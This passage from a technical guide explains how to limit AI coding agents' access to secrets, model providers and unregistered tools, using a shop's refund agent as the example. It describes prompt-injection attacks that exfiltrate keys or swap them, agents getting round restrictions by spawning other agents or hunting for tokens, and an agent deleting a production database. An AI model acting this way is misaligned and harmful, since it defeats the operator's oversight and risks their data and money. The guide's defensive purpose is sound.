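4. The handler forwards the request, and the code host sees an ordinary authenticated push.
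5. The result goes back to the sandbox.

In Managed Agents, a proxy acts as the broker for tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. Claude sends the proxy each call along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. Anthropic says even the harness never receives the credential.

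Some programs won't start without a key, so a broker may give them a dummy one. Docker's *Credentials* describes setting the variable to a value such as `proxy-managed`, while the real key stays on the host. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar placeholder; the customer registers the domains where the key may be used.

That list of domains is essential. Anthropic's technical documentation also describes an "unrestricted" setting, which substitutes the real secret in requests to any host that the sandbox's network rules permit. Pluto Security calls the vault the service's strongest security property, but notes that the default network rules permit the whole internet. With both settings unrestricted, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key before the request left.

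A broker can also stop a program from using its own key. Ubl and Arora explain that when the proxy at their company, Vercel, adds a credential header, it overwrites any header of the same name that the sandboxed code has set. This would block the attack on Cowork, in which a malicious file supplied the attacker's key for a permitted site, as long as the key was sent in that header.

| Design | Where the secret is | What an injected agent can do | What a thief can do later |
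|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | In the sandbox | Anything within the token's scope | The same, until it expires |
| Attached to a resource | In the sandbox's settings, unless the provider hides it | Anything the token allows on that resource | The same, if the token is readable |
| Broker | Outside the sandbox | Any request the broker will make | Nothing, if the broker holds |

The broker fits the second limit best, but it gathers many secrets in one place. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted the stored settings of as many as 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often include keys. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, say the attacker chained several flaws and moved between systems. A shop that uses a broker should therefore give it narrow, short-lived tokens where possible. Cloudflare prefers to avoid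 the complexity of issuing and replacing tokens, which is reasonable for small projects but leaves more to steal if the broker fails.

There is little independent evidence for any of these designs. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* places only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that sell the systems.

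### Restricting what the broker will do

A broker lets an agent use a credential without seeing it, which, as Ubl and Arora point out, prevents theft but not misuse while the program is running. A drafting agent that can't read the shop's code-hosting token can still push bad code through the broker, and a refund agent compromised by prompt injection could still issue refunds.

Some brokers limit the requests themselves. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found credentials scattered across startup scripts, project folders and files that any user could read. The company moved the credentials into a separate container beside each agent. That container limits how often the agent can make requests, where they can go and how large they can be. These limits would catch a program copying out a database, but they wouldn't catch an excessive refund, because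 a request to refund £5,000 is as short as one to refund £5.

The refund agent's broker therefore needs rules about payments. During drafting, the broker should have no real payment key and should connect only to the imitation service. It can still apply its production rules, so that the tests exercise them. Someone other than the drafting agent has to write those rules, for the same reason that the agent can't set the boundary of its own sandbox.

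| What the broker checks | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The agent may only create a refund or look one up | Changing the shop's bank details or sending money out as a payment |
| Target | The order belongs to the customer in this conversation and is undelivered, and the money returns to the original card | Refunding somebody else's order or paying an attacker's account |
| Amount | The order's total refunds stay within £50 and within what the customer paid | Repaying too much, or splitting a large refund into small ones |

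The amount rule has to count earlier refunds. Let *p* be the price the customer paid, *r* the amount already refunded and *a* the new refund. The broker should allow the refund only if

*r* + *a* ≤ min(50, *p*).

If the broker only checked that *a* was at most £50, the agent could refund a £200 order in four instalments without a person seeing it. Under the full rule, the broker would refuse the second instalment because it would bring the total to £100.

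The broker should take *p*, *r* and the delivery status from the shop's own records. If it takes them from the request, an injected agent can claim that a delivered order is missing. The broker should also record each refund before sending it. Otherwise, two £30 requests for the same £30 order could arrive together and both pass the check while *r* is still zero, and the customer would receive £60.

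Many small refunds could still add up. If the shop had 400 undelivered orders and the agent refunded £50 on each, it would pay out £20,000 without breaking any of these rules. A daily limit of £500 at the payment service would stop it after ten refunds that day. No rule about requests will catch a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never came when the courier failed to record its delivery. The shop already takes that risk when its staff handle refunds, and the £50 limit keeps the loss small.

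### Secrets in the candidate's own files

The finished candidate must not contain a credential either. The refund agent's code should refer to its key by name, such as `PAYMENT_KEY`, and the broker or release system should supply the value after promotion. The files can then be reviewed, tested and stored without exposing the key.

People often leave real keys in code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found a secret in 3.2% of *commits* (saved sets of changes) that named Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

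Commits made with Claude Code leaked 31 secrets per 1,000 in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, but only 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as human commits. From April they were also about twice as long on average, so for much of the year their leak rate per line may have been close to the human one. The yearly figure of 3.2% is approximate, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, which was August at 3.1%. GitGuardian may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently. People also chose what to commit, so the figures reflect the behavior of both the human and the agent.

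A candidate agent carries an extra risk because its tool list may include connection settings. In its summary of the report, GitGuardian says it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 still worked. Popular setup guides often tell users to put the key directly in the file. A drafting agent that follows such a guide could do the same when it configures the refund agent.

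Secret scanning can catch many of these before a merge by looking for the formats of known keys and for other strings that look like passwords. GitHub also blocks some pushes that contain common types of key, but keys for new services can go undetected until somebody adds their format. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025 and gave them as an example of this lag.

The shop should scan for keys before the agent pushes and again before the merge. Deleting a key from the latest version doesn't remove it from the branch's history, so the shop has to cancel any real key the scanner finds. It also has to find out how the key got there. A drafting agent with no access to real keys can't leak one, so a real key in a candidate means a person supplied it or the sandbox had a gap.

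### The real key that stays

A person can also put a real key into the test environment. Suppose the refund agent keeps failing because the imitation payment service returns an odd error. An engineer replaces the test key with the live one and points the tests at the real service, planning to switch back in five minutes. The test passes, but the engineer forgets to switch back, and the live key stays in the test environment.

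If the shop saves that environment as the starting point for later candidates, every new copy will contain the key. The next drafting agent may assume the key is for testing, like everything else in the sandbox, and run a few hundred sample refunds. Those refunds would take real money out of the account, even though no model had misbehaved.

A reminder to switch back is weak protection, so the shop should make the replacement fail:

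- The sandbox's network rules block the real payment service, so a live key is useless there even if someone pastes it in.
- The environment refuses to start if it finds a live key. Some payment companies mark live and test keys with different prefixes, which makes this easy to check.
- Each candidate starts from the approved recipe, never from a saved copy of an environment that someone has edited by hand.

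If the engineer needs to see how the live service behaves, they can run that one test themselves outside the sandbox, using a key that expires the same day, and then correct the imitation service to match.

### The case for trusting agents with secrets

In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) argues that the drawbacks of restrictions like these now outweigh their benefits. Gold, an experienced infrastructure engineer, lets his agents use his server login keys, network key and email password. The keys are in a vault, and commands fetch them by name, so the values usually stay out of the model's prompt, but the agents can read them directly if they need to. The vault is made by Clor, where he works.

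He gives three main reasons. Agents with production access can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which he would otherwise have to do himself. The latest models are hard to trick with prompt injection. And hiding a key achieves little if the agent still has full control of a production server, because it can erase the server without seeing the key.

The last point is right, and it is another example of the confused deputy problem. But it is a reason to limit what the agent can do with the key as well as hide it. Gold acknowledges that a proxy can limit and record access and make it easier to revoke. He objects that none of this helps when an agent has full control of production, which is a good reason not to give a drafting agent that control.

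His argument also depends on his stated practice of using only frontier models and working on his own trusted code. He says that opening a random GitHub project with this much access would be a "very bad idea". He still runs his agents in containers to guard against their mistakes, but he doesn't expect the containers to stop a hijacked agent. The shop can't as easily limit its drafting agent to trusted material, because the agent reads customers' complaints and installs strangers' packages.

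Trajectory Labs' tests support Gold on prompt injection, but the agent that deleted the PocketOS database did so without being tricked. It was running what its owner called the best model available, on the company's own systems, with rules against destructive commands. The case doesn't refute Gold, who uses newer models and says he would not have given older ones this much access, but it does show that he has to rely on more than a model's resistance to attackers.

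He compares his agents to inexperienced teammates, who might fall for a phishing email but still need access to do their jobs. The comparison works better for repairing an outage than for drafting. A company might give a new colleague production access to fix a live fault, but it has no reason to give them the payment key to write the first version of a refund program. An engineer who accepts the risk for his own servers may be making a sensible trade, since he saves time and would bear most of the loss himself. At the shop, customers would bear some of the loss, and the agent doesn't need the real key because it can write and test the whole refund program against an imitation service.

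## Limiting calls to model providers

The shop can test the refund agent without the real payment service, but the agent needs a language model to read customers' complaints. Under the third limit, the agent may not call a model provider on its own.

### Harness calls and candidate calls

When the shop tests the refund agent, two programs call a model. In a *harness call*, the drafting agent's harness sends its model the staff's request and the latest test results, and the model returns the next command to run. That command starts the tests in the sandbox. During the tests, the refund agent's code makes a *candidate call*, which sends a model the complaint about order 118 to decide whether to pay.

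Harness calls and candidate calls may go to the same model at the same provider. But the shop chose its harness and can review it once, while nobody has reviewed the refund agent's code. That code might call a model in an endless loop or send it anything the code can read. The limit applies only to candidate calls because the drafting agent can't work without harness calls.

A call's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a candidate call or a harness call. If the drafting agent runs a shell command that starts a second copy of Codex in the sandbox, that copy makes candidate calls, even if it is helping with the drafting. If the harness starts a helper agent from outside the sandbox and counts its calls, those are harness calls.

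The two are harder to separate when the harness runs in the sandbox. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, an October study of eight combinations of coding agent, model and reasoning setting. Each agent had an hour to write a test for a software requirement without seeing the code that fulfilled it. The sandbox could reach only the model provider over the network, and the finished tests ran in a container with no network access.

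The most successful combination produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, so agents can do a good deal of work without the rest of the internet. The study had no group with full internet access, so it didn't measure how much the restriction hurt their results. A rule based only on the destination can't distinguish the harness's calls from those made by a script the agent wrote.

### Reasons for the limit

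Someone who stole a model key could run up charges on the shop's account. A broker already guards against that, so key theft is no reason to stop candidates from calling models through the broker.

Data can leave in the calls themselves. A program can put the customer list in a prompt as easily as a complaint, and network rules that permit the provider's address will let it through. In the attack on Cowork, replacing the attacker's key would have kept the files from the attacker, but the provider would still have received them.

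Providers also offer tools that run on the provider's machines, such as OpenAI's hosted shell. A candidate that writes its own requests might use the shell to run commands outside the shop's sandbox, so the shop would have to reject requests that turn on such tools. Harness calls can also disclose data, because they send the model whatever the drafting agent reads. Using made-up orders keeps customers' data out of both kinds of call.

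A candidate might also get help from a second model without anyone knowing. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training queried an outside chatbot in September 2026. At the shop, the drafting agent's model might refuse to write code that collects customers' card numbers, but a chatbot with weaker safeguards might agree. The harness's log would contain the code but not the conversation that produced it. Test scores could also mislead the shop if, during testing, the refund agent consulted a stronger model than the one it will use in production.

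An allowlist blocks outside chatbots, but the drafting agent could still download a model and run it inside the sandbox, so the rules on downloads have to cover models too.

The argument that model calls make tests impossible to repeat is weaker. Qi and colleagues had five of their combinations write a sample of the tests two more times. Up to 24% of the pass verdicts changed, though overall pass rates moved by at most 4.5 percentage points. But the variation came from the drafting agents' own calls, which the limit allows. The refund agent's decisions will also vary in production, so tests that remove all variation would hide behavior the shop needs to know about. Recording every call is a better remedy because staff can then check whether new code or a different reply caused a test to fail.

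### What the calls could cost

The strongest reason for the limit may be spending. If the shop drafts 200 versions of the refund agent and gives each one 50 tests of 10 calls, it makes 100,000 calls. Providers charge by the *token*, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Assume that each call sends 4,000 tokens and receives 500, at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received:

- Input: 100,000 × 4,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $800
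- Output: 100,000 × 500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $500

The total is $1,300, or 1.3 cents per call. If the drafting agent adds a second agent that makes 10 calls to check each answer, the original 100,000 calls lead to another million, and the total rises to $14,300. If each of those million calls also led to 10 more, the total would be $144,300.

In general, if *N* calls cost *c* each and every call starts *b* more, down to a depth of *d*, the total is

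*cN*(1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*).

Halving the price per call only halves the total cost, while each extra level of agents multiplies it by roughly *b*. Switching to a model at half the price would therefore do little to limit spending if agents can keep starting other agents.

The assumed prices were common in November 2026. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists them for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Libnanews' *Costs of AI* lists them for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also charges them for the older Sonnet 5. It cancelled an increase to $3 and $15, which would have raised the shop's bill from $1,300 to $1,950. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same prices for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but only until 30 November, when they double.

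| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | 100,000 calls | With a further run of 10 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $65 | $715 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,300 | $14,300 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon from December | $4 / $20 | $2,600 | $28,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,200 | $57,200 |

The table assumes the same number of tokens for every model, although models divide text differently. Real bills could also be lower, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. GitHub found that more than 80% of input tokens in one of its workflows were cached. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million cached input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, so if 80% of the shop's input were cached, its $1,300 would fall to about $690, not counting any charge for storing the text.

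Longer prompts would cost more. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 made about 22 calls per test at a total cost of $0.68, or about 3 cents a call. Writing software involves more text than reading a complaint, but a refund agent that keeps a long conversation in its prompt could cost a similar amount per call.

### Keeping model calls in the harness

The simplest control is to let only the harness call models, as in OpenAI's split between harness and sandbox. OpenAI counts each model step as one turn, however many commands the sandbox runs between steps. A limit on turns therefore limits the harness loop's model calls, and one of OpenAI's examples sets it at 20. Turns don't include calls made by code inside the sandbox, so the network rules still have to block those.

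The shop could run the refund agent in the same way. The shop's own harness, outside the sandbox, would load the agent's instructions and tool list and call the model, and the sandbox would run only the tools. The candidate would need no code for calling a model. But every candidate would have to use the shop's standard loop, so the drafting agent couldn't try, for example, a design in which a cheap model sorts the complaints before a better one decides.

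Anthropic offers a version of this arrangement for companies that want to host the sandbox themselves. According to Red Hat, Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while a program on the company's machines fetches each command from Anthropic, runs it and sends back the result. The sandbox receives a key for this exchange but not the company's API key, and its network access can be limited to Anthropic's work queue.

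Red Hat says the company's data stays on the company's own systems and only "sanitized results" leave. But the model needs the output of one command to choose the next. If a command prints a customer's address, the address will go to Anthropic unless something removes it first.

### Proxies for model calls

When code in the sandbox has to call a model, a software team can route the calls through a proxy. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, coding agents such as Claude and Codex run in a container, and GitHub keeps their model keys in a separate API proxy. The agents send their model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and records details of each request and response.

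The proxy helped GitHub find waste. Each coding agent had logged its usage in a different format, but GitHub now gets one record per call in a single format, with the model, provider, time and number of tokens. The most expensive workflow in one project had a mistake in its list of permitted commands, which blocked every attempt to run a compiler. The agent used 64 turns reading source code to work out what the compiler would have reported. Because a badly written restriction can increase spending, the shop should look for blocked commands when a run costs more than usual.

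NVIDIA's OpenShell gives every sandbox a local address for models, `inference.local`. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, a call from the refund agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent's code sends its request to `https://inference.local`, with a placeholder key and any model name.
2. A router outside the agent's code checks that the request is of a supported type, such as a chat completion, and rejects it otherwise.
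3. The router removes the placeholder key and every header that isn't on a short approved list.
4. It adds the real key and replaces the model name with the one the shop has configured.
5. It forwards the request to the provider.

The candidate can't choose its own model or account, which prevents the kind of key swap used against Cowork. But the router handles only requests sent to the local address. If the code calls a provider's public address, OpenShell applies the ordinary network rules, so the shop must leave that address off the allowlist to block the call. NemoClaw leaves it off by default, according to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to give an AI coding agent access* (2026).

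A model key can also enter the sandbox through environment variables. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026) describes a separate system that supplies these variables for services, including Claude and Codex. The shop should check that this system hasn't supplied a usable model key.

Any code in the sandbox can use the local address, so the router alone doesn't separate harness calls from candidate calls. OpenShell's network rules can be more specific because they identify the program making a connection by its hash. In Red Hat's example, the agent's own program can reach a site but the download tool curl can't. The shop could use such a rule to let only Codex reach a provider. The rule would fail if the harness and the refund agent both ran under the same Python interpreter, since they would share a hash. The refund agent might also get around the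 rule by starting Codex and having it make the call.

### Permitted models, budgets and logs

OpenShell permits one provider and one model for all the sandboxes on a gateway. This is easy to enforce, but it can distort tests. If the refund agent requests a cheap model to sort complaints and a better one to decide refunds, both requests go to the configured model, so the shop tests a different design from the one it drafted. Configuration changes also reach running sandboxes within about five seconds, so an engineer who switches models during a comparison would give some candidates a different model from the others. For testing, a proxy that returns an error for a forbidden model is safer than one that silently substitutes another.

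The local address has settings for the provider, the model and the time allowed per request, but none for spending, so a spending limit has to be set elsewhere. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) describes a limit measured in credits worth one cent each. The number of tokens of each type is multiplied by that type's price, and the total is converted into credits. Limiting money works better than limiting tokens because a million tokens sent to Claude Fable 5.2 cost 80 times as much as a million sent to GPT-6 Luna.

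By default, a run may use 1,000 credits, or $10, according to GitHub's introduction to the product. At the shop, a normal candidate needs 500 calls, which cost $6.50. A candidate whose calls each start 10 more would need 5,500 calls and $71.50, but the limit would stop it after about 770 calls. If each of the 200 candidates had its own run, the shop could lose at most about $2,000.

GitHub also limits each workflow to 5,000 credits, or $50, in any 24 hours. This would stop the shop's batch after about eight candidates, so the shop would need a higher limit. But GitHub skips the daily check when a person starts a run by hand, because the person presumably wants it to run. It also skips the check when one workflow calls another, and leaves the limit to the caller. If an engineer started all 200 runs by hand, only the limit on each run would apply. Setting a limit to −1 turns it off.

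These limits depend on a correct price list. If GitHub's system can't fetch new prices, it gives a warning and keeps using the old ones. After Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled, a $10 limit based on the old list would have allowed $20 of spending. GitHub describes its cost figures as estimates that may differ from the provider's invoice.

A proxy that checks each request separately can also miss runaway spending. Each call in the shop's $14,300 example costs only 1.3 cents. Microsoft argues that cost tools should tag each call with the run it belongs to and act during the run, because the bill comes too late. The shop's proxy should choose the tag based on which sandbox sent the request. If candidates could choose their own tags, they could get a new budget for every call. Any further runs a candidate starts should draw on its original budget.

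The proxy also has to decide before it knows how long the reply will be. Let *B* be the budget, *s* the amount already spent or reserved, *i* the input tokens and *m* the longest reply the request allows, with prices *p*ᵢ and *p*ₘ per token. The proxy should forward the request only if

*s* + *p*ᵢ*i* + *p*ₘ*m* ≤ *B*.

As with refunds, it should record the full amount before sending the request. It can release whatever the reply didn't use.

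A call limit caps the cost of a stuck agent, but the task may still be unfinished when the agent reaches it. In the study by Qi and colleagues, one combination delivered no test in 59% of its attempts, mostly because it used up its 200 permitted calls exploring the project. The shop should record such a run as unfinished and check the log before raising the limit. GitHub's usage records would include the number of calls but not their text, so the shop should also save the requests and replies while it is working with made-up orders. Logs of real complaints would need the same protection as the customer database.

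### Testing an agent that needs a model

The refund agent's most important decisions come from its model, so blocking all model calls from the candidate would leave those decisions untested. The shop can replay recorded replies, use a stand-in model, or connect the agent to its production model through a metered proxy.

| Method | What it can test | What it fails to test | Provider charges for 200 candidates |
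|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | The code around the model | New instructions and new complaints | $6.50 to make one set of recordings |
| Stand-in model | The whole loop, including unusual replies | The production model's judgement | None if the shop runs the model itself |
| Metered proxy | The production model's decisions on sample complaints | Rare failures and later changes to the model | $1,300 |

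To use recorded replies, the shop saves each request with the model's reply and returns the saved reply when a test sends the same request. The tests are fast, and the model's replies are the same in every run. But if the drafting agent changes one word of the refund agent's instructions, the requests no longer match the recordings. The shop could ignore the instructions when matching requests, but this would hide serious errors. If someone changed the £50 limit to £500, the old reply would still follow the £50 limit, and the test would pass.

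The drafting agent shouldn't invent the replies either, because it may write only ones that its code handles well. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in agent-written tests. They planted small faults in working software and checked whether each agent's test caught every fault that the developers' test caught. The combination that passed 82.8% of the time met this standard for only 33.8% of the requirements. In one case, an agent built its own sample object instead of loading the project's sample file, and its test caught only 10 of the 110 faults. When the researchers told three combinations to use the project's own files and helpers, the share that met the standard rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Replies recorded from the production model and supplied by the shop should likewise make better tests than invented ones.

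A stand-in model can respond to new instructions. As NVIDIA's *What is the best way to route AI agent inference* (2026) describes, OpenShell can connect its local address to a model on the shop's own machines, so the refund agent's code needn't change and the complaints stay inside the shop. But a small model may misread a complaint that the production model would understand, or resist an injected instruction that the production model would follow. Passing or failing a test with the stand-in is therefore weak evidence of the agent's judgement in production.

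For some tests, a stand-in is better than the real model. The shop could write a short program that answers every complaint by requesting a £5,000 refund, and check that the broker refuses each request. A good production model might never make that request, so the refusal would go untested.

A metered proxy is the only one of these methods that tests how the production model applies the refund policy. Its results vary, so a candidate can score well by luck. If all 200 candidates handled 95% of complaints correctly, and the tests were independent, each would have a 7.7% chance of passing all 50, and about 15 would get a perfect score despite being no better than the rest. Running those 15 again on new complaints would cost about $98, and probably only one or two would get a perfect score again.

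The shop can save money by first using recorded replies and the scripted stand-in to remove candidates that crash or let the £5,000 refund through. It shouldn't use those tests to rank the remaining candidates, because they don't measure how well the instructions work. If half the candidates fail, testing the other 100 with the production model will cost $650.

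## Enforcing tool registration

A *tool* is an operation that an agent can request by name and that a program outside the model carries out. The fourth limit stops a candidate from using unregistered tools. For example, the refund agent's model might respond to a complaint about a late parcel by requesting £10 of store credit through `issue_store_credit`, a tool the shop has never registered.

### Registry entries

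A *registry* is a list of approved tools. Each entry needs enough detail for a program to check a call, and for staff to know whom to ask when something goes wrong. The shop's entry for its refund tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `issue_refund` | Lets the gateway find the entry |
| Owner | The payments team | Names who approves changes and answers for faults |
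| Input format | A reason, and an amount above £0 and up to £50 | Lets the gateway reject malformed calls |
| Version and hash | 1.2, with a hash of the definition and code | Reveals changes |
| Permissions | Create refunds through the payment broker | Limits the damage from a fault |
| Side effects | Moves money, which the shop may not get back | Shows how much review the tool needs |

The permissions field is only a description unless something enforces it. GitHub lets a workflow's author enforce it by giving each type of write its own access token, so a flaw in one tool doesn't expose the permissions of another.

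A tool name that the model requests can have one of four statuses:

| Status | Example | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted for this task | `issue_refund` | Check the call |
| Registered, but not for this task | `update_stock`, which the warehouse's agent uses | Refuse |
| Existing, but unregistered | The currency-conversion service that the drafting agent found online | Refuse |
| Invented by the model | `track_courier_van`, which nobody has ever built | Refuse |

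The gateway refuses both unregistered tools and invented ones, and it can't distinguish between them. The difference matters to whoever reads the log, because an unregistered tool may only need approval, whereas someone would have to build an invented one first.

### Checks at three moments

While the agent is drafting:

1. The harness selects the registered tools that this task may use.
2. It shows the model only those tools, plus one for reporting that a tool is missing.
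3. If the agent reports a missing tool, the harness records the request and the agent carries on without it.

Before the candidate runs, and again before promotion:

4. A checker outside the sandbox compares the candidate's tool list with the registry, and rejects any unknown name, wrong version or extra permission.
5. It also lists the packages that the code imports, and rejects any that the shop hasn't approved.

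Each time the running candidate requests a tool:

6. The gateway refuses the call if the task may not use that tool.
7. It refuses if the tool's definition has changed since approval.
8. It refuses if the arguments don't fit the registered format.
9. Otherwise it passes the call on and records it.

The run-time rule can be written compactly. Let *P* be the set of tools permitted for the task, *D*ₙ the current definition of tool *n*, *h*ₙ the hash in the registry, and *A*ₙ the set of valid arguments. The gateway allows a call to *n* with arguments *a* only if

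*n* ∈ *P*, *H*(*D*ₙ) = *h*ₙ and *a* ∈ *A*ₙ.

Suppose the drafting agent tries to make the refund agent offer store credit. None of the tools the drafting agent can see does this, so it reports `issue_store_credit` as missing and writes instructions to pass complaints that call for store credit to staff.

If it adds the tool to the refund agent's list anyway, the checker finds no matching entry and rejects the candidate before any test runs.

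The name might also first appear during a conversation, because the refund agent's model can request a tool that isn't on its list. The gateway then returns an error message that the tool is unavailable and that a person can take over. It should never substitute a registered tool, because choosing the one with the nearest name might turn a request for £10 of store credit into a £10 refund.

The checks before and during a run compensate for each other's weaknesses. A program can assemble a package's name while it runs, so a checker that only reads the code may miss the package. The gateway would still catch a forbidden tool call, but if the shop relied on the gateway alone, it would discover a basic design fault only after it had paid for the tests.

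### GitHub's tool gateway

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the workflow file lists the permitted writes and so serves as a small registry for one task. The compiler generates an input format for each type of write. For example, the `create_issue` tool requires a title and a body, while labels are optional. When the agent's job starts, the gateway loads the compiled list and offers only those tools.

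The author can also prevent the agent from making some choices. By default, a tool that acts on an existing issue uses the one that triggered the workflow. The author can name a different issue, or use a wildcard that lets the agent choose. The default works like a refund tool that can act only on the current customer's order.

The compiler calculates a hash of the configuration, and the system checks it before the workflow runs to detect tampering. The check would detect, for example, a change from one allowed comment to unlimited comments after compilation. It wouldn't stop someone who could edit the original file and recompile it, so that file needs branch protection too.

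GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists `report-missing-tool` as always available to agents, with no limit on the number of reports. GitHub's draft specification uses the older name `missing_tool` and requires it even in partial versions of the system. Without a way to report the problem, a blocked agent can only give up or improvise. Improvising can include looking for other tokens, as the agent in Anthropic's log did.

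A complaint containing an injected instruction could make the refund agent request a tool that exports the customer list, so staff should treat each report as an untrusted suggestion. If the harness stops an agent after several refused calls, it should make sure the report is still sent. Otherwise staff will see a failed run with no explanation.

If the author configures no writes, GitHub automatically enables `create_issue`, with a limit of one issue, unless the author explicitly switches it off. The shop should therefore review the compiled tool list, which includes such defaults, as well as the file its engineer wrote.

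To offer store credit through this system, the shop could write a custom job with a description and a list of inputs. The job would appear to the agent as another tool but would run separately after the agent finished. GitHub calls custom jobs separate trust boundaries, so the shop would have to review the job's own code and permissions.

### Fixed tool sets

Ark has the simplest kind of registry, since its five actions are written into its source code. A 70-line module checks that each reply from the model has the right format and requests a valid action. If the format is wrong, Ark prompts the model once to correct it, and a second failure ends the run.

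Such strictness requires a model that can follow the format. Valente first tried two open-weight Qwen models, which struggled to do so, then switched to GPT-5.4 mini.

*Articraft* (2026) describes an agent with a similarly small set of tools. The agent writes programs that build 3D models of objects with moving parts, such as desk lamps. Its seven tools are for tasks such as reading documentation, editing the program, running it and measuring the result. It can write to only one file and has no shell.

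In a user study, 125 students ranked objects from six methods, producing 5,000 comparisons. GPT-5.5 did far better with Articraft than in Codex, where it had general programming and web-search tools and came second to last. Articraft also gave the model a specialized code library, worked examples and automatic geometry checks, so the study can't show how much the small tool set helped. It does show that an agent can do better with fewer tools when they suit the job.

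### Evidence that a tool exists

A drafting agent may propose a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't work. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents revise another agent's harness. In each proposal's `capability_evidence` field, the proposing agent states what the change depends on and pastes output it has observed as proof. Under the instructions, an unverified dependency counts as a hallucination. New code must pass two tests, one showing that the call works and one showing that its result reaches the model.

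One proposal came from a run on 103 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general reasoning with tools. The existing web tool kept returning empty pages from Wikipedia, so the proposing agent wrote a new tool, WikiTextFetch, which requested the text through Wikipedia's API. As evidence, the agent pasted one result showing 10,529 characters from an article on a railway line and another showing that the full text would reach the model.

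After the change, the number of solved tasks rose from 77 to 82. Five of the seven tasks listed in the proposal as likely to benefit went from failing to passing, which suggests that the tool worked. But the same proposal also reversed harmful edits from the previous round. The score before those edits was 80, so the net gain over the earlier best was only two tasks.

This evidence shows that a tool works, but not that anyone has approved its use. The proposing agent also had a shell and web access to gather it, which would break the shop's limits if the tool were unregistered. The shop could instead ask its drafting agent for a description and a suggested test, then have a checker with access to the real service run the test.

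### Registering a tool that an AI has written

Suppose the drafting agent writes `prorate_refund`, which calculates the refund when only part of an order arrives. The tool is new, so the shop can't look up its record or its publisher.

Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, proposes a way for an agent to revise its own instructions and tools after each session. The paper distinguishes the safeguards in the prototype from those it recommends for production:

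| Risk | In the prototype | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous code | Search for forbidden strings, such as `curl` and `sudo` | Parse the code and permit only listed imports, such as `math` and `json` |
| Access to other systems | A separate working folder for each tool | A container with no network and with limits on memory and running time |
| Faulty code | Version history and rollback | Unit tests before registration, with quarantine for tools that fail |

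Costa's description of the overall design includes unit tests without network access, but they are absent from the list of safeguards in the prototype.

Under the recommended process, a checker would first parse `prorate_refund` and find that it imports only `math`. The tool's tests would then run in a container with no network. If the tool failed, it would stay in quarantine, outside the registry, and staff would see the failure. If it passed, the shop could add it to the registry with its hash, and any later edit would restart the process. The shop should supply some of the tests itself, because a drafting agent that misunderstood the refund policy could repeat the mistake in its tests.

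A list of permitted imports is clearly better than a search for forbidden strings. A tool can download a file with Python's own web library without containing the word `curl`, but the import check would stop it because that library isn't on the list. But a tool can still reach forbidden modules through permitted ones. In common versions of Python, `json` imports `codecs`, which can open files. The container is therefore necessary even when every import looks harmless.

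Costa's framework also uses ratings to decide which changes to keep. A change takes effect immediately and stays if the average user rating rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. Otherwise the system tries one repair and then rolls the change back. If ratings typically vary by about one star, a rise of 0.05 stars would be significant only with roughly 2,200 ratings before the change and as many after it.

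Ratings are also the wrong test for a tool that gives away money, because customers would probably give high ratings to an `issue_store_credit` tool that gave credit to everyone who asked. The shop could use ratings to compare approved tools, but it should finish its safety checks before customers can reach a new one.

Costa tested the prototype on his own technical-support work over about 300 sessions and 80 updates to its instructions. He reports no results for tools that the system wrote, so the recommended process is sensible but untested.

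### Shell access

A shell is hard to register usefully because it accepts almost any line of text as input. An agent with a shell could use `curl` to contact the unregistered currency-conversion service, and the gateway would detect only a permitted call to the shell.

Ark avoids this by letting its model request the tests but not choose the command that runs them. But the tests can still do anything Python can. *Articraft* has the same gap, because its tool for compiling a model runs the program the agent has just written. Removing the shell reduces what an agent can request directly, but an agent that can write and run code can still do much of what a shell would allow.

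The registry therefore depends on the sandbox. If the network rules block the currency service and the broker holds the payment key, an agent using `curl` can neither reach the service nor spend the shop's money. The gateway is then the only route to anything outside. Shell access can coexist with a gateway. GitHub, for example, offers a command-line program through which agents can request its registered writes, and those requests still go to the separate write job.

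The shop's drafting agent probably needs a shell to install packages and start the imitation payment service. The refund agent doesn't need one, so its tool list should not include a shell.

### MCP registries and company allowlists

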